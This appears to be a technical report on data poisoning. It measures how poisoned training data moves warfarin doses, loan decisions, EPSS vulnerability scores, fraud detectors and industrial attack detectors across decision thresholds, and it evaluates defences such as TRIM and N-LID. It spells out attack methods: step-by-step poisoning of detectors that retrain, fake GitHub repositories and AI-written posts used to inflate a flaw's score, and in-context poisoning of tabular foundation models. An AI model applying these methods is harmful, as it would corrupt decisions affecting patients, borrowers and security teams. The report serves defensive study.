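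Each row has its own quantiles, so a column does not describe one group of patients. The middle column shows that half of the starting doses were below 30 mg and that, under ridge, half of the changes were smaller than 150.99%, but not that patients on 30 mg had a 151% change.

The paper's summary calls some of these figures averages. For example, it says that half of the patients had their doses changed by an average of 139.31%, but if the table is right, this is the smallest change in that half. At a poisoning rate of 8%, which takes only about 41 false records, the figure for half of the patients was 75.06%. The paper does not say which model this figure is for.

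The changes are absolute, so they don't show whether a dose rose or fell. But a dose cannot fall by more than 100%, so unless the models predicted negative doses, which linear models can do, at least half of the patients had their dose raised substantially.

The text describes the starting doses as predictions of the clean models, but 21 and 52.5 mg a week are exactly 3 and 7.5 mg a day, which look more like prescriptions. If they are prescriptions, the "changes" include errors that the clean model would have made anyway. *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) used data from the same international database and found that ordinary linear regression missed the true dose by an average of 9.28 mg a week, when the mean dose was 32.33 mg. Errors of that size could account for much of the smallest changes in the table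 but not for a typical change of 140% or 150%.

The attacker did not need the real training data either. Jagielski and colleagues built poisoned records from a substitute set of patients and used them against the original models. On the warfarin data, these records produced an MSE 9% higher for LASSO and 30% higher for ridge than records built from the real training set did.

### From doses to dose categories

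Doctors have established cut-offs for unusually low and high doses of warfarin. *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009) treats 21 mg a week or less as low and 49 mg or more as high. In that study, 46.2% of patients needed a low or high dose. *A population study of clinically actionable genetic variation affecting drug response* applied the same cut-offs in Qatar, where 10% of people had a low predicted dose and 5% had a high one.

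A patient on 30 mg a week leaves the middle group if the dose falls by 30% or rises by 63%. The table applies several of the published changes to that patient.

| Size of change | Where it comes from | Dose after a fall | Dose after a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.54% | Ridge, 20% poisoning, 0.1 quantile | 20.5 mg, low | 39.5 mg, middle |
| 75.06% | 8% poisoning, half of patients | 7.5 mg, low | 52.5 mg, high |
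| 87.50% | Ridge, 20% poisoning, 0.25 quantile | 3.8 mg, low | 56.3 mg, high |
| 139.31% | LASSO, 20% poisoning, median | Impossible | 71.8 mg, high |
| 150.99% | Ridge, 20% poisoning, median | Impossible | 75.3 mg, high |

So a typical change moves this patient into another group in either direction, even at the lower poisoning rate.

The published quantiles also give a minimum for the share of all patients who changed dose group. Under ridge with 20% poisoning, half of the doses rose to at least 2.5 times their starting value, assuming no negative predictions. Multiplying a dose by 2.5 moves every patient in the middle group into the high one, and moves patients out of the low group if they started above about 8.4 mg. It does not reclassify patients who started below about 8.4 mg (fewer than 10% of the total) or at 49 mg or more (fewer than 25%). Even if all of these patients were in the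 half with the largest changes, at least 15% of all patients must have changed group. The same calculation gives 15% for LASSO.

The real rate is probably much higher, since the calculation assumes the most favourable overlap and leaves out everyone in the other half. But if the starting doses are prescriptions, the 15% measures the poisoned model against the patients' real doses, not against the clean model. Clean models also put many patients in the wrong group. The better of the 2009 study's two algorithms, which used genetic data, correctly identified only 49.4% of the patients who needed a low dose and 24.8% of those who needed a high one.

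The counts depend on the cut-offs. Liu and colleagues define low and high as the bottom and top quarters of doses within each population, so 30 mg a week is high for an Asian patient, intermediate for a white patient and low for a Black patient. They note that doctors may consider any change of more than 20% clinically significant. At least 90% of the changes in the warfarin experiment were larger than that, so most could matter to a patient even if the dose didn't cross a cut-off.

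### Loan decisions

In *POTs* (2018), Kulynych, Overdorf and colleagues poisoned a credit model to help people it wrongly refused. The title stands for "protective optimization technologies", tools that let people affected by a system push back against it without its owner's cooperation. The researchers describe their use of poisoning as protective and not adversarial, but it is still data poisoning by the definition used here.

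The experiment used a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applications, 70% of which ended in repayment. A logistic regression model trained on 800 applications correctly classified 75.5% of the other 200. The target group was applicants with little money in their bank accounts whom the model rejected although they would have repaid.

In the scenario, volunteers take out loans and repay them, and the bank later retrains its model with these loans included. The new records are accurate, since each volunteer really applies and repays. The volunteers can only use applications that the current model would accept. To simulate them, the researchers took repaid applications from outside the target group and varied the details an applicant could change. They retrained the model with each candidate added, scored the result and built the best set step by step. The score rose when error in the target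 group fell, and dropped when other people's results changed. The method assumes that the volunteers know the bank's training data, although Kulynych and colleagues expect the poison to work on similar models too.

Adding ten applications, equal to 1.25% of the training data, reduced wrongful refusals in the target group by nine. In a more realistic version, where other people also took out 10 or 50 loans before the bank retrained, the reduction was seven. Wrongful refusals outside the target group did not change on average.

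Nine is a count of decisions that crossed the line between refusal and approval, and neither the radio study nor the warfarin study provides such a count. The figure is a net count, however, and covers only one kind of error. The model also granted more loans to people who would not repay, so more than nine decisions changed in total.

The bad loans jumped when the volunteers added the seventh application, rather than increasing steadily, because the poison had begun to change the weight the model gave to the purpose of the loan. An evaluator who tested only six applications would have missed the jump. The researchers acknowledge that the attack moves the harm to the bank, and they question whether easier access to expensive loans would help poor borrowers in the long run.

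### Comparing the three results

The results are hard to put on one scale because the attackers had different aims and the researchers measured different things.

| | Radio transmitters | Warfarin | German loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Ridge regression | Ridge and LASSO | Logistic regression |
| Clean training examples | 502 | About 467 | 800 |
| Poison | 20% of the training data | 8% or 20% of the training data | 10 applications |
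| Attacker's aim | Larger errors of any kind | Larger errors of any kind | Fewer wrongful refusals in one group |
| Published result | Share of scores that changed by 10% or 50% | Quantiles of the change in dose | Change in the number of wrong decisions |
| Direction of change | Not given | Not given, but mostly upwards if no dose is negative | From refusal to approval |
| Category changes | Unknown | At least 15% of patients, by the calculation above | At least 9 decisions |

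The loan attack needed far less poison, but this does not mean that logistic regression is more fragile than ridge regression. The added loan applications were chosen to affect one small group, while the other two attacks targeted everyone. Each study also provides its strongest evidence for a different claim. The warfarin study shows that poisoning can move a regression model's output by a very large amount. The loan study shows that a few well-chosen records can change realistic decisions, and the radio study shows widespread shifts whose importance is unknown.

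### Newer experiments that count category changes

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 report category changes, and none appears to tabulate moves between three or more risk bands. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that researchers have not widely studied how well regression models withstand poisoning. In finance, the survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) says attackers "might" poison credit scores. In one experiment it reviews, on forecasts of prices and returns, changing 10% of the labels raised losses by more than 130%.

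The largest recent count of flipped decisions comes from *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, which covers 30 datasets with two classes each. Each poisoned row is an exact copy of a target with the wrong label. Among targets that the clean model had classified correctly, one such row flipped 98.7% for a random forest, 52% for CatBoost and 1.8% for logistic regression, averaged over all the datasets. The paper also ran a control that most poisoning studies lack, in which the copies carried the true label, and no targets flipped in any of these three models.

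The study focuses on tabular foundation models, which are pretrained and take the labelled rows as input when they make a prediction. One poisoned row flipped 53% of targets for TabICL and 65% for TabPFN, two models of this kind. Among the targets that flipped in TabPFN, the score for the wrong class rose from 0.11 to about 0.77 on average. The ranking of all other entities hardly changed.

The order of the models is surprising given the results of *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which changed labels to reduce models' overall performance. On images of clothing, the random forest lost at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, while a linear classifier lost up to 6.6. A likely reason for the difference is that a forest averages out scattered wrong labels, but an exact copy of a target follows the same branches as the target in every tree. An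 evaluator therefore can't use a model's resistance to indiscriminate poisoning as evidence that individual entities are safe.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports that changing the labels of 48 training examples, 0.5% of the total, made a vehicle classifier label 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so a large drop was unlikely, but that doesn't explain why accuracy didn't fall at all. Either the clean model already mislabeled many trucks as something other than cars, or the poisoned model improved on other vehicles.

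In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) estimate how many training labels an attacker must change to flip the classification of one chosen entity. Their estimates averaged about 3% of the training labels on census income data and 31% on loan data. The method counts every label that the new classifier disagrees with, including those that the clean classifier would also have got wrong. This inflates the figure where the classes overlap, and can make a model look safer than it is. They also ran the older relabelling method of Yang and colleagues on the same loan data. It found an answer for only 60% of the entities, but for those it needed an average of 42 changed labels out of 11,200, or 0.4%. After retraining, the older method produced the desired class in 46% of the loan tests, compared with 93% for the newer one.

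## Judging when a modest shift matters in security

A reclassification table shows how many entities moved between categories, but an operator also needs to know what those moves cost. Some are very expensive, but moving a harmless entity out of the "high" category saves money because no one spends time on it anymore.

### Putting a cost on each move

Suppose poisoning moves Dᵢⱼ dangerous entities and Hᵢⱼ harmless ones from category i to category j. Write dⱼ for the cost of treating a dangerous entity as category j, and hⱼ for the cost of treating a harmless one that way. The expected harm is a sum over all the cells of the table:

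harm = Σ [ Dᵢⱼ·(dⱼ − dᵢ) + Hᵢⱼ·(hⱼ − hᵢ) ]

Entities that stay in their category add nothing.

In the worked example, two poisoned points moved 167 entities from "high" to "medium" and 205 from "medium" to "low". If the clean scores are well calibrated, the average clean score in each group equals the share of its entities that are hostile. The 167 had clean scores between 0.7 and 0.8, so about 125 of them are hostile. The 205 had clean scores between 0.4 and 0.52, averaging 0.46, so about 95 of them are hostile.

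The losses depend on what the operator does with each category. Suppose the entities are logins, and the operator ignores low-risk logins, sends medium-risk ones to a reviewer and blocks high-risk ones. The losses below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| | Low: ignored | Medium: reviewed | High: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if the login is dangerous | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Cost if the login is harmless | 0 | 2 | 9 |

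The next table applies these costs to the worked example. The last column repeats the calculation for an owner who loses 60 units instead of 6 when the system ignores a dangerous login.

| Move | Dangerous | Harmless | Harm if a missed threat costs 6 | Harm if it costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High to medium | 125 | 42 | 81 | 81 |
| Medium to low | 95 | 110 | 65 | 5,195 |
| Total | 220 | 152 | 146 | 5,276 |

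Without poisoning, the system's ordinary mistakes already cause the first owner about 2,250 units of losses, so the attack increases total losses by 6%, even though it reclassifies 37% of the logins. The second owner's losses rise by 69%.

The first owner loses little because the thresholds match the losses from each action. At a score of 0.4, ignoring a login has an expected loss of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, and reviewing it has the same expected loss, 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4. Poisoning therefore does little harm when it pushes an entity from just above the threshold to below it. The harm grows in proportion to the distance between the entity's unpoisoned score and the threshold. Doubling a small shift roughly quadruples the total harm, since twice as many entities cross and each adds twice as much harm on average.

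For the second owner, ignoring a login at 0.4 costs 24 units, while reviewing it still costs 2.4. Going by cost alone, this owner should review every login that scores above about 0.03. The threshold might be at 0.4 because the reviewers cannot handle more logins. If so, every login that falls below it is a serious loss, however close it was to the threshold. With an attack a tenth as strong, 46 entities change category, and the first owner loses about 3.5 units and the second about 290.

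Both calculations assume that the attacker did not choose which entities to move. A login with a score of 0.41 is dangerous 41% of the time on average, but a login is certainly dangerous if an attacker poisoned the model to get that login ignored. If 13 such logins move from "medium" to "low", the first owner loses 39 units, compared with about 0.3 for the 13 that the weaker indiscriminate attack moved there. Well-chosen thresholds therefore protect well against indiscriminate poisoning but poorly against targeted poisoning.

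### What makes a small shift expensive

A small shift in risk scores can reclassify many entities only if many score close to a threshold. The effect of reclassifying them depends on what crossing the threshold triggers, and automatic action is the riskiest because nobody reviews the entity first. *When AI Meets Wall Street* argues that finance is especially exposed because a model's output can block a transaction or approve a loan and then feed into another automated process.

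Operators can reduce this risk by making the automatic response mild. Ghantasala and colleagues suggest asking for stronger authentication when a login has a high score. A harmless user whose score crosses the threshold then loses a few seconds instead of a day's work. They expect organisations to require human approval for actions that restrict access, and would let the system act without approval mainly where the threat is familiar and the classification confident.

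When the review queue is full, each harmless login that poisoning adds to it displaces another login, so the harm spreads to entities whose scores never changed. The cost formula misses part of this harm if it uses a fixed cost per review, because an extra review does little harm on a quiet day but may displace a real threat on a busy one. A team with time to spare can absorb a modest rise in false alarms.

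Retraining can make the harm last. A lender that wrongly approves a borrower can learn from the default, but one that wrongly refuses a borrower gets no repayment record that would reveal the mistake. In login monitoring, wrong approvals are harder to discover, because someone investigates a blocked login while the system records an ignored one as normal behaviour. Errors that make a dangerous login look safe are therefore the most likely to enter the next training set. Ghantasala and colleagues warn that their feedback loop can reinforce its mistakes if analysts wrongly dismiss alerts.

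The total harm also depends on how long the shift lasts. If half of the harm remains after each retraining, the total over time is twice the harm in the first period. If 90% remains, the total is ten times the harm in the first period. An attack that is soon diluted by clean data may therefore matter less than a smaller one that is reinforced by the system's own decisions.

A shift does little harm when few entities score near the threshold, when the actions on either side of it have similar consequences, or when another source of information would trigger the same action. The radio experiment includes neither thresholds nor the consequences of each action, so its widespread score changes cannot show which of these conditions applied. Software flaws are a better test because their scores and many of the inputs are public.

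### How the Exploit Prediction Scoring System works

Companies have far more known software flaws than they can repair. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of hundreds of companies in which the typical company repaired 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) helps companies choose which flaws to repair. A working group at FIRST, an international association of security incident response teams, develops EPSS, and the company Empirical Security generates the scores that FIRST publishes each day (Empirical Security, *EPSS Models*).

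Each score is the estimated probability that sensors somewhere will record an attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. The first version was a logistic regression with 16 inputs, simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. Version 3, which Jacobs and colleagues describe, used 1,477 inputs and many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs included the flaw's age, its vendor, words in its description, the number of references to it, posts about it on Twitter (now X), and whether anyone had published code that exploits it.

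The training labels come from intrusion detection systems and decoy computers run by four organisations. A flaw counts as exploited on a given day if any of the four records an attempt, even a failed one. Over six and a half years, they recorded attempts against 6.4% of the 192,035 published flaws.

Risk Based Prioritization's independent guide, *EPSS Thresholds*, notes that FIRST doesn't tell users which cut-off to choose. Teams weigh *coverage*, the share of exploited flaws they would repair; *efficiency*, the share of their repairs that go to exploited flaws; and *effort*, the share of all flaws they would have to repair. Lowering the cut-off raises coverage but also effort. Empirical Security's *Explore Model Thresholds* describes a tool with sliders for trying different combinations. Many organisations attach a repair deadline to each category, according to Empirical Security's comparison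 of effort and coverage, *EPSS*. A flaw that crosses a cut-off may therefore have to be fixed in days instead of months.

In December 2022, a cut-off of 36% gave version 3 its best balance of coverage (67.8%) and efficiency (78.5%), with an effort of 3.5%. Lowering the cut-off to 8.8% raised coverage to 82% and effort to 7.3%.

By these figures, only 3.8% of all flaws scored between 8.8% and 36%, a density of about 0.14. Lowering every score there by one percentage point would push about 0.14% of all flaws, or about 270, below a typical cut-off in that range. The density in the worked example was 1.667, about twelve times as high. Flaws are even scarcer at higher scores. GitHub's *Dependabot helps users focus on the most important alerts* (2025) puts the share of flaws that score above 50% at about 0.5%.

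EPSS version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scores all of the more than 318,000 published flaws. Its result for ranking exploited flaws above the rest improved from 0.514 to 0.633 on the same data, on a scale where a random guess would get about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The developers also recalibrated the probabilities and improved the classifier that recognises published exploit code.

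### Raising one flaw's score from outside

*Exploiting Trusted Systems* (Ikar, 2024) describes a test for the security company Morphisec. Ikar picked an old flaw, CVE-2017-1235, that had few mentions on Twitter and no exploit code on GitHub. He had ChatGPT write posts about it and published them, then created a GitHub repository that was named as if it held an exploit but contained only one empty file.

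The flaw's score rose from "0.1" to "0.14", and it moved from the 41st percentile to the 51st. Ikar calls the scores probabilities, but they must be percentages, because a flaw with a probability of 0.1 would have been in roughly the top 7% of the version 3 data of December 2022. The estimated chance of exploitation therefore rose from 0.1% to 0.14%, an increase in probability of 0.0004.

This tiny shift raised the flaw's score by 40%. It also took the flaw past about a tenth of all scored flaws, because scores at the bottom of the scale are extremely crowded. The density there is about 250, well over a thousand times the density between 8.8% and 36%. With a cut-off at 0.12%, small changes to many flaws' scores could have caused serious disruption. But Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* lists 1%, 10% and 50% as common cut-offs, and the flaw stayed well below all of them,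 so its priority would not have changed. A company that repaired the top 15.5% of flaws by percentile would not have reached it either.

Ikar changed two inputs for one flaw at about the same time, so the test does not show which one affected the score. There was no comparison flaw, but coincidence is unlikely because the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier. The score for a flaw with more warning signs might have moved further, since the effect of exploit code in a tree-based model can depend on the other inputs.

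Ikar altered only one flaw's inputs, so the test did not poison the model. The test was closer to evasion, although he aimed to raise a score. Other flaws could lose a place in the ranking, but their scores did not depend on his posts. The test still shows that an outsider can add false information to the data the system collects. If the developers keep that information when they train the next version, it becomes part of the training data.

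An attacker could make published exploit code look like a weaker warning sign by creating fake GitHub repositories for flaws that nobody exploits. Jacobs and colleagues counted 4,049 flaws with exploit code on GitHub, so adding fake repositories for another 4,049 would halve the share of exploited flaws in that group. A model trained on the poisoned data might then give lower scores to dangerous flaws that do have exploit code on GitHub, even though the attacker never touched them. An attacker could in principle also tamper with the labels, because sending attack traffic to the right sensors creates a record of an attempted exploit.

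Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might poison the GitHub and Twitter data. They had seen no evidence of it in practice, and they reasonably argue that using many separate sources reduces an attacker's influence on the result, but they left a proper investigation to future work. They also did not try to filter out automated posts at the time. The better code classifier in version 5 may ignore an empty file, but Empirical Security reports no test against fakes.

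### How many flaws change priority with a new version

Every new version of EPSS reclassifies some flaws even without data poisoning, which provides a baseline for judging a poisoned version. Nobody seems to have published a full reclassification table, but the evaluation of version 3 contains enough data to calculate the minimum number of flaws reclassified. Jacobs and colleagues tested versions 2 and 3 on the same flaws and the same month of attacks, each at the cut-off that best balanced coverage and efficiency.

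| | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 16% | 36% |
| Share of all flaws selected | 4% | 3.5% |
| Selected flaws that attackers tried to exploit | About 3,500 | About 5,300 |
| Selected flaws with no recorded attempt | About 4,200 | About 1,450 |

At least 1,800 exploited flaws must have joined the list, and at least 2,750 others, more than a third of the old list, must have left it. A team that switched versions and cut-offs together would have seen at least 4,500 flaws change priority, about 2.3% of all flaws.

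These changes were an improvement, since each change counted in the minimum corrected a mistake. A poisoned version that moved 4,500 flaws the wrong way would have the same reclassification rate.

A team that kept its old cut-off could also see its workload change. Version 4 of EPSS, released in March 2025, added evidence from malware and from attacks detected on individual computers. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* puts the number of flaws with signs of exploitation at about 12,000 a month. Empirical Security found that this changed how effort varies with the cut-off, and that the lines for versions 3 and 4 cross at a score of about 2.5%. The same cut-off would therefore select more flaws than before on one side of that score and fewer on the other.

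Phoenix Security's *EPSS V4 is coming, prepared?* looked at the score changes before that release. Most were close to zero or within 0.1%, but the scores of a few flaws fell by 90% or more. It did not count how many scores crossed a cut-off.

Score histories show how individual flaws' scores changed on the day version 5 was released. The score rose from 0.04% to 0.71% in cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* and from 0.09% to 0.69% in cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613*. It fell from 4.84% to 1.06% in cvelogic's *CVE-2026-9513* and from 0.52% to 0.23% in cvelogic's *CVE-2025-5813*. The first change was about 17 times as large as the one Ikar caused, yet none of the four flaws crossed 1%, 10% or 50%. Four examples are too few to draw reliable conclusions about the other 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security offers paying customers scores from versions 3, 4 and 5 side by side, so a customer could build the missing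 table in an afternoon.

Release day is also when poisoned training data would most likely take effect. Version 3 slowly lost accuracy over two years, which suggests that the model stays the same between releases and only its inputs change each day. An attacker's changes would then arrive with thousands of legitimate ones, and a team that saw one flaw drop off its list would have little reason to suspect poisoning.

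Some of the most dangerous flaws have a second safeguard, which is the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Nucleus Security studied 22 flaws added to the list between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that the median EPSS movement was 121 times larger after listing than before. If a team repairs everything on the list anyway, a falsely low score does no further harm once a flaw appears there. The score is dangerous before listing, when the team may have little else to go on.

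### Fraud detection

*When AI Meets Wall Street* reports an experiment in which Kure and colleagues (2025) swapped the labels of randomly chosen pairs of honest and fraudulent insurance claims. With 5% of the labels flipped, the model's recall (the share of fraudulent claims it catches) fell from 88% to 47%. Out of every 1,000 fraudulent claims, the poisoned model would miss 410 more than the clean one.

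Poisoning 5% of a dataset's labels can corrupt a much larger share of the labels for a rare class. Suppose 500 of 10,000 insurance claims are fraudulent. If an attacker marks 250 fraudulent claims as honest and 250 honest claims as fraudulent, half of the fraud examples carry the wrong label. A type of fraudulent claim that would have scored 0.8 might then score around 0.4, below a threshold of 0.5. If it still scored clearly higher than honest claims, the insurer could recover much of the lost recall by lowering the threshold. The insurer therefore can't tell from a fall in recall at one threshold whether the model has lost its ability to distinguish fraudulent claims from honest ones.

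Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, doubt that fraudsters could shift a bank's risk scores by poisoning its training data. The data is generally not available online, and payment systems process so many transactions that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to add enough to affect the model much. The paper therefore focuses on evasion, where a fraudster only has to make one transaction look normal.

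The number of labels an attacker would have to change is a strong argument against random label flipping as a practical threat. In a training set of 10 million transactions, 5% is half a million, and the bank sets the labels after an investigation or a customer's complaint. A fraudster can get a false label into the data by committing a fraud that nobody notices, but half a million unnoticed frauds would be a disaster for the bank even if they didn't affect the model.

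It is weaker against an attacker who adds honest transactions that resemble fraud, much as the volunteers in the loan experiment added real repaid loans. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million transactions are fraudulent and look quite unlike ordinary ones. Adding 10,000 genuine purchases that imitate them would halve the share of fraud among transactions of that kind, though the additions would make up only 0.1% of the data. For one type of fraud with 200 known cases, 200 purchases might be enough. The relevant comparison is with the number of similar transactions, which may be small even at a large bank.

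Lunghi and colleagues did not test their argument with an experiment, and the survey's figure is for an attacker who can change labels at will, so neither establishes how exposed a real bank is. Together, they suggest that a large payment network is at little risk from crude poisoning of its whole model. Volume of data gives less protection to a small insurer or a bank facing a rare type of fraud.

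### Industrial detectors that retrain on quiet data

When plant operators retrain their attack detectors to keep up with ageing equipment, they can leave out any data that raised an alarm, an obvious precaution. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021; first released in 2020) tested this precaution against an attacker who controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector.

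The detector is a neural network that compresses a short sequence of readings and then tries to reconstruct it. It raises an alarm if the reconstruction error stays above a threshold for a whole window of time. The attacker wants to send a false reading later, for example that a full water tank is nearly empty, so that the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows.

The simpler of the two attacks works in small steps. The attacker first tries a signal halfway between normal behaviour and the planned false reading. If that would raise an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step. Once a signal passes, the detector retrains on it and learns to classify it as normal, and the attacker starts the next step from there. The other attack uses derivatives to choose the steps. Both must also avoid triggering alarms on normal data, which could reveal the attack.

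On artificial signals that ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, with an alarm threshold of 0.2, the better attack got the detector to accept false readings up to 0.9 away from the true value, as long as they stayed within the signal's normal range. Beyond that range, the limit was 0.3 to 0.5, partly because the network's last layer restricts its output. Reaching 0.9 took between 12 and 85 poisoned sequences, or 1.2 to 8.5 times as much data as the original training set, so an attacker would have to control the sensor for a long time without anyone noticing.

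Kravchik and colleagues then simulated seven attacks using recordings from a small water treatment plant built for research. The table shows how many of the attacks they hid, depending on how many consecutive readings the detector modelled together.

| Readings modelled together | Hidden by small steps | Poisoned sequences needed | Hidden using derivatives | Poisoned sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
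| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1 to 11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 31 | 5 of 7 | 1 to 9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4 to 35 | 5 of 7 | 5 to 21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5 to 39 | 4 of 7 | 9 to 11 |

A stricter threshold of 0.1, instead of the usual 0.2, applied to three of the seven attacks in the table. Two of these change the reading gradually, by about a millimetre of water per second. At 0.2, one or two poisoned sequences had been enough to hide either of them.

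The threshold here determines both what raises an alarm and what may enter the training data, so an operator who raises it to avoid false alarms also lets the attacker take larger steps. Kravchik and colleagues found that it could be as low as 0.05 on the plant data without causing false alarms, so the usual setting let attackers take larger steps than necessary. Running two detectors with different sequence lengths also slowed the attack. In one test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences against one detector, 5 against the other and 62 against both together.

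Excluding data that raised an alarm limits how fast the attacker can move the detector, but not how far. With unlimited time, the attacks could make the detector accept almost any reading that its last layer allowed. In practice, natural changes in the plant can interfere with a long attack, and a person may spot it. The study measures only whether the planned attack stays hidden, so it does not show how many other attacks a poisoned detector would miss.

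Later systems, including the login monitor of Ghantasala and colleagues, have the same weakness. *When AI Meets Wall Street* describes a 2024 experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which an attacker added a few malicious examples before each retraining of a classifier. The share of wrong classifications was 0% after the first round, 0.21% after the fifth, 0.73% after the tenth and 30% by the fifteenth.

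The data was artificial and had only two features, so the exact figures mean little for a real system. We would expect a jump like this if the decision boundary first crossed a region with few entities and then reached a crowded one. An owner who compared each new model only with the previous one would have seen almost nothing for ten rounds. Comparing each one with the first model as well would have shown the total shift in scores and how close the boundary was to the next large group of entities.

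## Testing whether a defence keeps entities in their categories

For an operator, a defence works if it keeps entities in the categories they would have had without the poisoning. Researchers almost always report the defence's effect on the MSE instead, but the MSE can fall while a small group of entities stays on the wrong side of a threshold. A defence can also move entities into different categories itself, because most defences discard or give less weight to some of the unpoisoned training data.

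An evaluator can separate these effects by training four models, one for each combination of clean or poisoned data with or without the defence, and comparing the other three with the clean, undefended model.

| Model compared with the clean, undefended model | What the reclassification rate measures |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, undefended | The effect of the attack |
| Clean, defended | What the defence changes when nobody attacks |
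| Poisoned, defended | What an operator who uses the defence would experience |

Suppose an attack reclassifies 37% of entities without a defence and 5% with one. If the defence reclassifies 4% when there is no attack, most of the 5% may come from the defence rather than the attacker. No published study of the defences below reports all three rates.

### Defences built for random outliers

Statisticians designed the oldest methods to handle faulty measurements, not attackers. Huber regression penalises a training example by its squared error while the error is small. Beyond a cut-off that the model's owner chooses, the penalty grows only linearly with the error, so an example with a very large error has no more influence on the fitted line than one just past the cut-off.

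RANSAC (random sample consensus) fits a model to a small random sample of the training data and counts how many examples lie within a set distance of the model. It repeats this many times and keeps the model with the highest count. The owner has to choose the distance, the sample size and the number of rounds.

Both methods assume that bad examples stand out from good ones. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that this assumption fails in data with many features, where noise also puts good examples far from each other.

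### TRIM

TRIM comes from the 2018 study that also poisoned the warfarin model, and its designers had attackers in mind. The owner must supply n, the number of clean examples, which amounts to knowing how many are poisoned. TRIM then works as follows:

1. Fit the model to n examples picked at random.
2. Calculate the error of every training example under that model.
3. Keep the n examples with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
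4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

The worked example shows when this succeeds. The attacker again adds points labelled 0 at x = 1, where the five clean points are labelled 0.8. The table gives the score at x = 1. The Huber cut-off is 0.1, and TRIM is given the correct n and starts from a fit to all the data.

| Poisoned points | Poisoning rate | No defence | Huber | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
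| 2 | 16.7% | 0.571 | 0.760 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 28.6% | 0.444 | 0.720 | 0.800 |
| 6 | 37.5% | 0.364 | 0.083 | 0.000 |

With a threshold of 0.6, both defences keep these entities in the "high" category when there are two or four poisoned points. With six, both do worse than no defence. The wrong labels outnumber the right ones at x = 1, so the fitted line passes closer to the poisoned points than to the genuine ones. TRIM removes all five genuine examples at x = 1 and keeps five of the six poisoned ones.

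The result depends on which points are the majority at x = 1. Adding another 990 clean points at x = 0 would reduce the six poisoned points to 0.6% of the training data without changing any score in the bottom row. TRIM can therefore fail a small group even when the overall poisoning rate is very low. TRIM has a proven guarantee, but Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that it limits the mean error on the clean training data and does not cover individual predictions.

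### Weighting examples by their surroundings

Weerasinghe and colleagues designed a defence that looks at where a training example lies in relation to its neighbours. In a flat sheet of points, doubling the distance from one point takes in about four times as many neighbours. In a solid block it takes in about eight times as many. *Local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) uses this growth to estimate how many dimensions the data has around a particular point. For k neighbours at distances r₁ to r_k, the largest being r_max, the estimate is

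LID = −1 / [ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_max) ]

A point with neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a LID of 1.7, and one with neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 has a LID of 8.5. The *neighbourhood LID ratio*, or N-LID, is the average LID of a point's neighbours divided by the point's own LID. A point with a LID of 1.7 whose neighbours average 8.5 has an N-LID of about 5. Poisoned examples tended to have high N-LIDs in the researchers' data, but their values overlapped with those of normal examples.

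The defence keeps every example but multiplies its squared error by a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for higher N-LIDs. One version bases the weight on a likelihood ratio, which divides how common the example's N-LID is among normal examples by how common it is among poisoned ones. The owner must therefore know how N-LID is distributed in both groups. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest learning this by simulating an attack, relying on experience or asking an expert to identify some poisoned examples. They admit that this version assumes a defender knows more than they would in practice.

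The other version needs no information about the attack. It rescales the N-LIDs to run from 0 to 1 and gives an example with rescaled value v the weight 1 − √(2v − v²). This convex curve reduces weights sharply, so an example a tenth of the way up the scale keeps 56% of its weight and one halfway up keeps 13%.

### Results on the radio network

The next table shows how each defence changed the MSE on the simulated transmitters, compared with an undefended ridge model trained on the same poisoned data. The stronger attack produced the changes in risk that the study reports. The milder attack starts from less extreme labels.

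| Defence | Stronger attack | Milder attack | What the owner must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-LID, likelihood ratio | −20.5% | −29.4% | N-LID distributions of normal and poisoned examples |
| N-LID, convex curve | +0.3% | −3.5% | Number of neighbours |
| TRIM | +31.8% | +6.8% | Number of clean or poisoned examples |
| RANSAC | +20.4% | +61.6% | Distance, sample size and number of rounds |
| Huber | +28.6% | +7.2% | Cut-off between small and large errors |

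TRIM, RANSAC and Huber all did worse than no defence. The convex version of N-LID, which is the one an owner could realistically use, made almost no difference. (It did much better on house prices, where it cut the MSE by about two thirds.)

The study's main result about individual transmitters is that, with the likelihood-ratio version of the defence, no transmitter's risk *rose* by more than 10% at a poisoning rate of 20%. Without the defence, nearly half of the risks changed by at least 10% at that rate.

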